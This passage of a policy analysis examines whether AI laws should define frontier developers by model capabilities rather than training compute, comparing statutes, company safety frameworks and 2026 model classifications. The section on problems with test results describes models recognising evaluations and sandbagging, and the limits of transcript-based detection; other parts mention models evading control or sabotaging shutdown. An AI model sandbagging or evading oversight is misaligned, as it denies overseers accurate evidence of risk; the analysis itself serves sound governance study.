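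Doubling progress is also a much stronger condition than doubling researchers' output. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, and faster coding doesn't make the experiments run faster. Suppose, for illustration, that progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by computing power. With computing power fixed, a laboratory would need four times the research labour to double its progress, because √4 = 2. So a company whose staff write code twice as fast may still be far from Anthropic's threshold. A statute that said only "doubles AI research" would not specify whether it meant researchers' output or overall progress.

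At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The companies consult outside experts and sometimes share models with government testers, but none of the three documents lets an outsider overrule the company on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

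OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. A law could attach its own consequences to these thresholds, but it would first have to distinguish them from another kind of number already in the statutes.

### Capability is not the same as harm

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both refer to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures define harm by its size and are not capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do or help someone do.

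A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen passes OpenAI's High threshold even if it is never released and nobody is hurt. By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act defines "covered incident" to include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. If an expensive AI system sent ambulances to the wrong addresses and twelve patients died, that would be a covered incident, provided its operator met the other tests, even if the system had no ability in biology or hacking. The same incident would not reach the FRONTIER Act's figure.

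The two bills also use their figures differently. The Kill Switch Act's are part of the definition of an incident, so for that kind of incident somebody has to count deaths or losses after the event. (The bill has other kinds, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, which need no victims.) The FRONTIER Act puts its figures in the definition of a risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to harm on that scale, from a single incident involving any of three things:

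- The model provides help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

To apply this definition before anything has gone wrong, a company has to estimate what the model can do, how many people would try to misuse it, how often the safeguards would fail, and how bad the result would be. A capability test addresses only the first of these, so it is narrower than a risk assessment. It is also easier to repeat, because the result does not depend on a guess about how many people would try to misuse the model.

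In practice, the companies mix capability and risk in their thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 covers the ability to help with weapons, but only those that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Google DeepMind's levels for weapons and cyber depend on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk estimate than to a test score. A legislature that copied Google DeepMind's cyber level into a statute would be adopting a forecast of harm rather than a measure of hacking ability.

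The companies also focus on larger disasters than the statutes do. OpenAI selects the dangers it tracks partly by whether they could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The statutory figures are 50 people and $1 billion. For biology the gap may not matter much, since a novice with a working pathogen could easily exceed either figure. It could matter for cyber, where an attack that destroyed $3 billion of property would be well above the statutory figure but well below OpenAI's. A developer writing thresholds to comply with SB 53 should therefore check that those thresholds would catch a model capable of a disaster on the smaller, statutory scale.

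The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause applies only to assistance "that is not publicly available". The bill also excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Suppose someone has already released the weights of a model that gives useful advice on nerve agents, and a second company trains a model that gives the same advice. The second company can't rely on the exclusion, because the existing source is a foundation model, but it could argue that the weapons clause doesn't apply because the advice is now publicly available. The sponsors probably did not intend that, and they could fix it by adding "other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause.

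Anthropic's draft bill uses a definition of harm to limit when the government may block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. A finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would presumably be strong evidence, but Commerce would still have to show that the danger was near.

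Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft bill would never let Commerce set standards for what counts as a safe model. If so, the department could not turn a capability threshold into a general rule, even after several judges had relied on one.

### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

A law can use capability thresholds in four ways. It can require developers to write their own, let a regulator designate models because of their capabilities, require a regulator to consider capabilities when changing what the law covers, or make a published threshold part of the definition of a frontier developer.

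American law so far mostly requires developers to set their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers. RAISE has a similar requirement, and neither statute sets their level.

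The FRONTIER Act would follow the same approach. A large frontier developer would need a framework explaining how it identifies the risk thresholds it uses, how it assesses each model against them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The framework would also have to cover the use of third parties to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds. Each year the developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Illinois has adopted a similar requirement for annual independent compliance audits, starting in 2028, according to Tam's survey *United States*.

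A company can pass a compliance audit of this kind even if its threshold is so high that no model is likely to reach it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring very large frontier developers to have a licensed outside verifier assess whether the framework itself is adequate. The standard for adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with a dangerous capability could meet it if its benefits were large enough.

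Under the federal bill, the developer could also change its thresholds without permission, though it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to its framework. The constraint would be the minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Under Secretary of Commerce must issue within 180 days of enactment and review every year. These must address each item a framework has to contain, including the thresholds. The bill does not make clear whether the Under Secretary could therefore cap how high a company sets its biology threshold, because "minimum requirements" could mean a minimum level of caution or only a minimum level of detail.

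A common capability threshold would also need a common test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, because the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist.

These thresholds would not affect which companies are covered, whatever the Under Secretary did. A company has to publish them because it already counts as a large frontier developer based on compute and money. Larkmoor, the hypothetical company whose group includes a wealthy marine insurer, would have to publish thresholds in California. It would have no such duty under the FRONTIER Act, even if its model could do everything in the table, because its group has spent too little on AI for it to count as large.

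### Officials who designate models or redraw the law

Under the EU AI Act, a model's capabilities can determine which rules apply to it. The Act defines the "high-impact capabilities" in Article 51 as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute above 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has them.

A provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or it learns that the model will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. A provider that objects to a designation must wait six months before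 asking for a reassessment.

When it designates a model, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how readily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
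- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

Suppose Larkmoor trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, using 6 × 10^24 operations. In California the small model would not be a frontier model. In Europe it would fall below the threshold for the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it if it matched the leading models on demanding benchmarks, and Larkmoor would then have the heavier duties.

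Article 51 designates models by capability, but not by the dangerous capabilities in the companies' frameworks. A model could qualify by being excellent at law and accounting. Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, the standard rises as they improve. A model that could help a novice make a weapon in 2026 would be just as able to do so three years later, but it might no longer match the most advanced models. If its training compute was below 10^25, the capability test in Article 51 might not cover it, whereas a fixed threshold such as CB-1 would.

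European regulation addresses biology, cyber and loss-of-control risks mainly through the duties that follow designation. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to define risk tiers that are, where possible, measurable and based on capabilities, so here too developers write their own thresholds.

The Kill Switch Act would give the US Secretary of Homeland Security wider discretion. When updating the bill's coverage each year, the Secretary would have to consider not only capabilities but also the cost of compliance for small businesses and the need to cover entities whose activities have the "potential to advance artificial intelligence capabilities in national security", including cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. As worded, the last factor concerns what an entity's work might contribute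 to national security capabilities, so a defence contractor with a harmless product might fit it better than a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice.

The bill sets no level, test or weight for any of the factors. The Secretary could add every system that passes a certain hacking test, or could consider capabilities and leave the definition unchanged, and a company reading the bill today could not tell which to expect.

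President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the process would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", so coverage would depend on what a model can do.

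Covered status has few consequences for a developer. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and that the order states it authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. A classified threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme because a developer can submit its model to find out whether it is covered. Under a statute with penalties, a company could break the law without being able to look up the threshold it had crossed.

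### Published thresholds as the definition of a frontier developer

No bill, draft or regulation of autumn 2026 appears to define a frontier developer by the companies' published thresholds or a public version of them. The June order comes closest, but it classifies models for a voluntary program, and its threshold is secret. Some of the other proposals have no public text yet, so this could change.

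The framework behind Anthropic's draft, which the company published in June, defines the developers it targets by size rather than by capability. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Hashim says the draft itself includes provisions on automated AI research, but these concern how to handle the risk.

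The disclosure and audit duties in Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would concern recursive self-improvement, which Lau and colleagues describe as AI building new models largely without people. Such duties might need a threshold for autonomous research, but based on the available descriptions, they would apply to companies already covered.

The SAFE AI Act is at an even earlier stage. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlines the sponsors' promised requirements for "frontier labs" and emergency authority over dangerous models, but does not define who would be covered. The sponsors say they are still seeking advice on the text. Press reports on the Senate negotiators' September draft describe the new federal powers but not a capability test for who would be subject to them.

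Several other proposals use capabilities for a different purpose. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require the NSA to review models already covered by the bill before their release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Each review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. MeriTalk does not report how the bill defines a covered model, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations, so coverage could still depend on a capability test.

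Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a similar approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate text then calls for a plan that summarizes the test results on weaponization, self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, and recommends standards and licensing requirements based on those results. This order seems sensible, because a capability definition written after a few years of testing would have better evidence behind it than one written now.

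Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation that includes mandatory safety thresholds, which a company would have to meet before advancing its models further. These thresholds measure how well a company controls its models, unlike CB-1 and CB-2, which measure how dangerous the models are. Amodei also proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop more advanced ones. A legislature would need to define "powerful", and could do so with a research-capability threshold.

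Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban depends entirely on what a system can do, but it would prohibit a class of systems rather than determine which developers have duties.

Using published thresholds to define a frontier developer is therefore a drafting option for now. A legislature could keep the 10^26 test and add a second route into the definition. A clause modelled on the companies' biology thresholds might read:

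> "Frontier model" also means a foundation model that, when used with tools available to its users, enables a person with a basic technical background to create a known biological weapon.

The state definitions of a frontier developer depend on training a frontier model, so a company that trained such a model could become a frontier developer however little compute it had used. The drafters would also have to adjust the developer test where, as in California, it separately mentions the amount of computing. (Whether anyone could apply such a clause before training is a separate problem, and a serious one.)

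The drafters would have to choose between copying a company's threshold into the statute and referring to it. A copy is stable but goes out of date. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of danger, but the company removed that category in 2025. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 2026 system cards instead use CB-1 and CB-2, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. A statute that had copied either company's earlier wording would now contain a test that the company no longer uses.

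If the law referred to whatever thresholds the companies currently publish, it would stay up to date, but a company could change the law's reach by revising its own threshold. It would also be unclear whose threshold applied to everyone else. A laboratory that had tripled its pace of research would be a frontier developer under Anthropic's figure but might not be one under OpenAI's. If each company's own threshold applied only to that company, those that published nothing would have no threshold. SB 53 would not fill this gap, because it requires thresholds only from companies that are already large frontier developers.

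A legislature could avoid these difficulties by having an agency write one public threshold, borrowing the companies' wording where it is good. The legislature would still have to specify who decides whether a model has crossed it. If the developer decided, it could stay outside the law by interpreting its test results in its own favor. If a regulator decided, the process would resemble European designation, except that the regulator would look for a particular dangerous ability rather than general parity with the best models.

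## Whether a capability threshold can fix who is covered

The argument for defining frontier developers by what their models can do has four steps:

1. The purpose of a frontier AI law is to prevent severe harm.
2. Training compute is only loosely related to the harm a model could do.
3. Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, measure that danger more directly.
4. So the law should cover companies whose models reach a dangerous level in evaluations.

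This is a good argument for some duties. A company whose model can break into well-defended computers should protect the model's weights from theft, however many operations the training took. But each step of the argument needs some qualification.

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence as well as prevent harm. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed, and presents SB 53's disclosure duties as a way to ease it. If the law applied only to models already known to be dangerous, it would depend on some of the evidence it is supposed to collect. Defenders of a capability test can reply that disclosure is a fairly light duty, so a compute threshold could trigger it while a capability threshold triggers more burdensome duties, such as limits on release. That seems right, but compute would still determine which companies the law covers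 first.

It is easier to accept that compute is a weak measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. A loose proxy could still be good enough if the companies with the most dangerous models all exceed the threshold anyway, but defenders of capability thresholds reply that some dangerous models may come from elsewhere, for instance through distillation. A compute count also does not fall when a developer makes a model less dangerous, whereas a test of hacking ability would reflect a decision not to train a model on cyber tasks. According to the AI blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic deliberately made that decision for Opus 5, and the model cannot chain attacks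 together as the company's Mythos 5 can.

Evaluations are also less direct than they sound. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and a benchmark score is only a proxy for capability. The best reply is that some evaluations barely need a proxy. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a real browser and uses it to take over the computer, the tester has observed the dangerous ability directly.

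Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a good measure of danger can still be a poor way to decide which developers the law covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. But it concedes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators mostly use compute, revenue and spending.

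The main definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was a capability test. It covered large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make weapons. A model met the definition even if it was released with safeguards. But the Secretary of Commerce never replaced the order's placeholder threshold, which was a count of computing operations, so in practice that count determined who had to report.

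### Two classifications from 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cyber. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August while Astra was still in development, initially reported that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. OpenAI based this statement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

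On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This score was limited evidence because OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, and because the Critical level concerns unknown flaws and novel attacks. The company therefore built a second benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level, and used two previously unknown flaws.

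Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is less clear to outsiders how it fits the wording of the threshold. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first, which matches OpenAI's summary of its finding, requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. The second requires a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. It does not require many systems, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much direction the experts gave Astra. OpenAI may have had more evidence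 than it published, and it was free to interpret its own words. But a company that wanted to avoid a legal duty could have concluded from the same results only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. The CB-2 conclusion rests partly on a comparison with the earlier Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, also relies on comparison with an earlier model. Such comparisons save work, but an error about the earlier model would carry over to its successors.

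On AI research, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its development that it could attribute to AI, and it reported that external testing was consistent with this finding. One external tester, the nonprofit METR (2026), had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, but it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. A legislature that wanted outside confirmation of a legal classification would have to require a different kind of review.

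### Problems with using test results

*Legal Considerations* notes that developers and outsiders generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until after training. It concludes that a capability definition makes it difficult to regulate development, though a law could still regulate the period between training and release. Such a definition is also circular, because if a law covers only models that reach CB-1, a company with an untested model has no duty under it, not even a duty to test. A separate rule could require everyone to test, but it would need a cutoff to avoid covering a student's small model, and the obvious cutoff is compute.

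Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it, while a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. Results can also change with the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and memory) and with the version tested. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra come from a version with special access for defensive work, not from the default product. That version is the better one to test if the worry is stolen weights, because a thief need not keep the product's safeguards, but a statute would have to specify that it be used.

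Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that a test of whether that model could time harmful actions strategically was under-elicited enough to weaken Anthropic's own confidence in the result. Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a regulator could prescribe a minimum effort, including a set number of attempts, specified tools and a version of the model trained not to refuse. This would make results more repeatable, but an effort that is adequate this year might not be adequate next year.

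Small test sets add statistical error. Suppose the legal threshold were a 60% success rate on a set of 20 tasks like OpenAI's, and a model solved 14 of them, or 70%. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate would run from about 48% to 85%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold.

Another difficulty is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use without saying so. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

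Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. This method works only if a sandbagging model's visible reasoning sometimes reveals the sandbagging, and thezvi doubts that developers can count on that as models improve. If one transcript in a thousand revealed it, a sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none, and even a perfect grader would then find nothing.

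Evaluations are better at showing that a model falls within a definition than at showing that it falls outside one. A model cannot fake a working attack on a browser, so the finding that Astra is dangerous holds even if models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A finding that a model falls short of a threshold is weaker, because inability, poor elicitation and sandbagging can all produce the same result.

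Companies that classify their own models may also benefit from finding less capability. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence against the most cynical version of this worry, since the company put the model in its highest category and delayed parts of its development and release. But OpenAI had written the rule and could decide that its own safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days after the classification. Companies would be less willing to apply a label that brought audits and penalties. Classification also leaves plenty of room for judgment. thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated", meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them, and that the company is relying on impressions instead.

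Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part voluntarily and have substantial leverage over the terms. An evaluator that needs access to the next model may feel pressure to soften its findings about the current one.

A company that sets its own capability threshold can also change it. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy described CB-2 partly in terms of help for moderately resourced expert teams. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, version 3.3 instead requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new wording is harder to satisfy, because a model could help a competent team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading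 expert. The change also matters to the Opus 5.5 finding, which relies on failures that limit the model's ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise".

None of this shows that Anthropic revised the wording to get that result, and a careful company should revise its thresholds as it learns more. But if a statute followed the company's wording, the revision would have the same effect on coverage whatever the motive.

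The tests also change. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test a model's behavior rather than its abilities, and added Astra's results on the new versions 19 days after release. A legal threshold based on a test score would have to specify the version of the test.

The same model could also cross one company's line and not another's. If Anthropic had trained a model identical to Astra, there would have been no cyber level in the company's February policy for it to reach. A single public threshold would fix this for cyber, but not entirely for AI research, because whether a model meets a threshold such as "doubles the pace of progress" depends on the laboratory as well as the model. The same weights might double progress at a company with plenty of chips for experiments and make little difference at one with few. Defenders could say that this is appropriate, since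 the first company is closer to a dangerous acceleration. But then a developer could not learn its status from testing the model alone, and because the acceleration must be "sustained", it would have to wait for months of data.

Finally, coverage may begin midway through training. Astra must have acquired its cyber abilities some time before the August tests detected them. If a statute had applied to models at the Critical level, its duties might have begun at that unknown moment, on 7 August, or on 1 September. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large, paused reinforcement learning run, one of several meant for future versions of Astra. It had set new security requirements first but had not yet announced whether the current version was Critical. A grace period would help with paperwork but would do little for security, because someone could steal the weights before it ended.

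### Fair notice, agencies and private standards

The due process clauses of the US Constitution require a law to give people fair notice of what it demands, and a court can refuse to enforce one that is too vague. A law that uses words like "significant" can still be valid. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation faces a less strict test, partly because businesses can study the rules in advance and may be able to ask for clarification. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when the penalties are civil, as they are under SB 53.

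In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a statute is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not merely because that fact is sometimes difficult to prove. "Solves 12 of these 20 tasks within 100 attempts each" would be a clear rule, even if two laboratories disagreed about a particular result. "Enables a novice to create a known weapon" is less clear because it doesn't specify how many novices have to succeed or how much other help they may have.

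A legislature could avoid most of the vagueness of a capability threshold by naming a test. It could also penalise only companies that knew, or should have known, that their model met the definition. That would protect a company that tested carefully and got a misleading result, but the "should have known" standard would still cover one that chose not to test.

A test written into a statute goes out of date, so Congress would probably leave the details to an agency. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of the Department of Energy, which in 2010 defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to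 the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better. If a statute used the term "frontier model" without defining it, and an agency interpreted the term to include a hacking benchmark, a court could reject that interpretation.

Congress can avoid this by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term, but the power it grants must be broad enough to allow a new capability test. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise existing numbers would not be, while the AI Kill Switch Act's power to update the whole definition, with capabilities among the factors to consider, probably would.

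The Kill Switch Act's grant of power is broad enough to raise the question of how much power Congress may delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This standard is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. Some lawyers expected the Court to tighten the standard, but it kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

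The major questions doctrine is probably the greater risk. It requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can claim a power of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of system that needs little compute. A court might reject the change even though the statute directed the agency to define the technical conditions. The Kill Switch Act makes that outcome less likely because it mentions capabilities. These doctrines limit Congress and federal agencies, while state legislatures are subject to any limits in their own constitutions.

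Delegation is also slow, because issuing or amending a federal regulation usually requires notice and public comment, which takes several months to several years. An agency can skip steps for good cause, but a court may later find that it lacked good cause. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days. US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s had a similar problem, even though they used a simple measure of computing speed. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, so officials kept raising it, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

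A statute could stay current by adopting whatever thresholds the leading companies publish, but this approach would be the hardest to defend in court. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. A law that applied Anthropic's latest definition of CB-2 to a rival laboratory would look similar.

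Private bodies can still contribute if a public official makes the final decision. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role in running a federal telecommunications fund because the company was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission. When a federal agency incorporates a private standard into its regulations, it adopts a particular edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the agency approves them. Under that approach, Anthropic could still have rewritten CB-2, but the legal threshold would not have changed until an official approved the revision.

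Holding each company only to a threshold it sets for itself, much as SB 53 does with safety frameworks, raises less of a *Carter* problem because no company makes rules for another. But if that threshold determined coverage, a company could set it to exempt itself from the law.

### Three ways to keep capability in the definition

A legislature could combine capability with other tests. The table shows how well three designs meet the criteria in California's statute and the FRONTIER Act.

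| Design | Foreseeability | Simplicity | Verifiability by outsiders | Fit to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then a capability test | Good for the duty to test, poor for the heavier duties | Moderate | Depends on access to compute records and the model | Good above the compute threshold, poor below it |
| A presumption of danger that the developer may rebut | Good, since the law applies until a regulator accepts the rebuttal | Simple rule, complicated rebuttal | Poor unless outsiders can repeat the developer's tests | Includes some harmless models |
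| Designation by a regulator after outside testing | Poor before the decision, excellent after it | Simple for the developer, demanding for the regulator | Good | Good, but may come late |

If compute were the first filter, developers would have to test any model trained with more than a certain number of operations, and only models that reached a dangerous level of capability would bring heavier duties. This removes the circularity, because the duty to test no longer depends on the result. The compute threshold should be fairly low, because if a model must meet both thresholds before the heavier duties apply, they won't cover any dangerous model below the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^25 operations would miss fewer dangerous models than one of 10^26, but more companies would have to pay for testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a definition could have several thresholds, any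 one of which is enough, so that it also covers specialised models with dangerous abilities but poor general scores. One of these could be a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in Biden's order.

A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of uncertainty to the developer. A model above the compute filter might count as dangerous until its developer showed otherwise. OpenAI's precautions in August and Anthropic's decision to "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities are voluntary versions of the idea. The EU's presumption is similar, though it concerns high-impact capabilities in general. A presumption of danger would have applied to Astra by 7 August at the latest, and OpenAI could not have rebutted it.

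The presumption gives developers a reason to test, since missing evidence counts against them. But they also have a reason to test badly, because weak elicitation produces failures they can use to rebut the presumption. A regulator should therefore require proof that the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities, as well as low scores, and have someone else repeat the most important tests. Under the presumption, Anthropic would have had to show that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2. A comparison with Mythos 5.1 would help only as far as the earlier judgment about that model was sound, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 made that judgment with some uncertainty.

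The legislature would also have to decide how much proof is enough. No developer can rule out a hidden ability, so requiring certainty would make the presumption permanent. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, which would let a regulator accept an imperfect rebuttal if the model seemed well below the dangerous level.

Mistaken precautions also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of a harmless model could face the same interruptions while its developer waited for a decision. Brundage and colleagues mention rapid exemptions by technically knowledgeable regulators as one way to reduce such errors.

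Designation largely solves the problem of fair notice, since a company would learn from the decision that the heavier duties applied to it. It also takes the final judgment away from the developer. The difficulty is finding enough testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at the specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes that test frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This might be faster than building a private industry of assessors, and companies would not pay their own examiners.

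OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would require a government evaluation before release, but would let the developer go ahead without penalty if the evaluator missed its deadline. The Institute objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the evaluator was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

A designated company may also sue to overturn its designation. In December 2014 a council of US financial regulators decided that the insurer MetLife was important enough to the financial system to need extra supervision, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision. A fifteen-month delay would matter more in AI, because models change so quickly. Congress could keep the duties in force during an appeal, at the risk of burdening a company that eventually wins.

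These designs work better together than separately. A regulator cannot test models it doesn't know about, so designation needs a compute filter or some other reporting rule to find them. The presumption could then apply during testing. Even this combination would probably miss some dangerous models. A small distilled model like Larkmoor's could fall below the compute filter, and the regulator might hear of it only through a tip.

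## Who counts as the developer of a model

One company may pay for a model, another may run the training, a third may buy the weights, and a fourth may fine-tune them for hospitals. The American texts treat whoever trains the model as the developer, while the EU looks to whoever brings it to market.

| Instrument | Who is the developer | Must that person's own computing reach the threshold? | Is a release needed? |
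|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | Yes, the person must have used, or intend to use, enough | No |
| SB 315, engrossed text | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough computing | Unclear | No |
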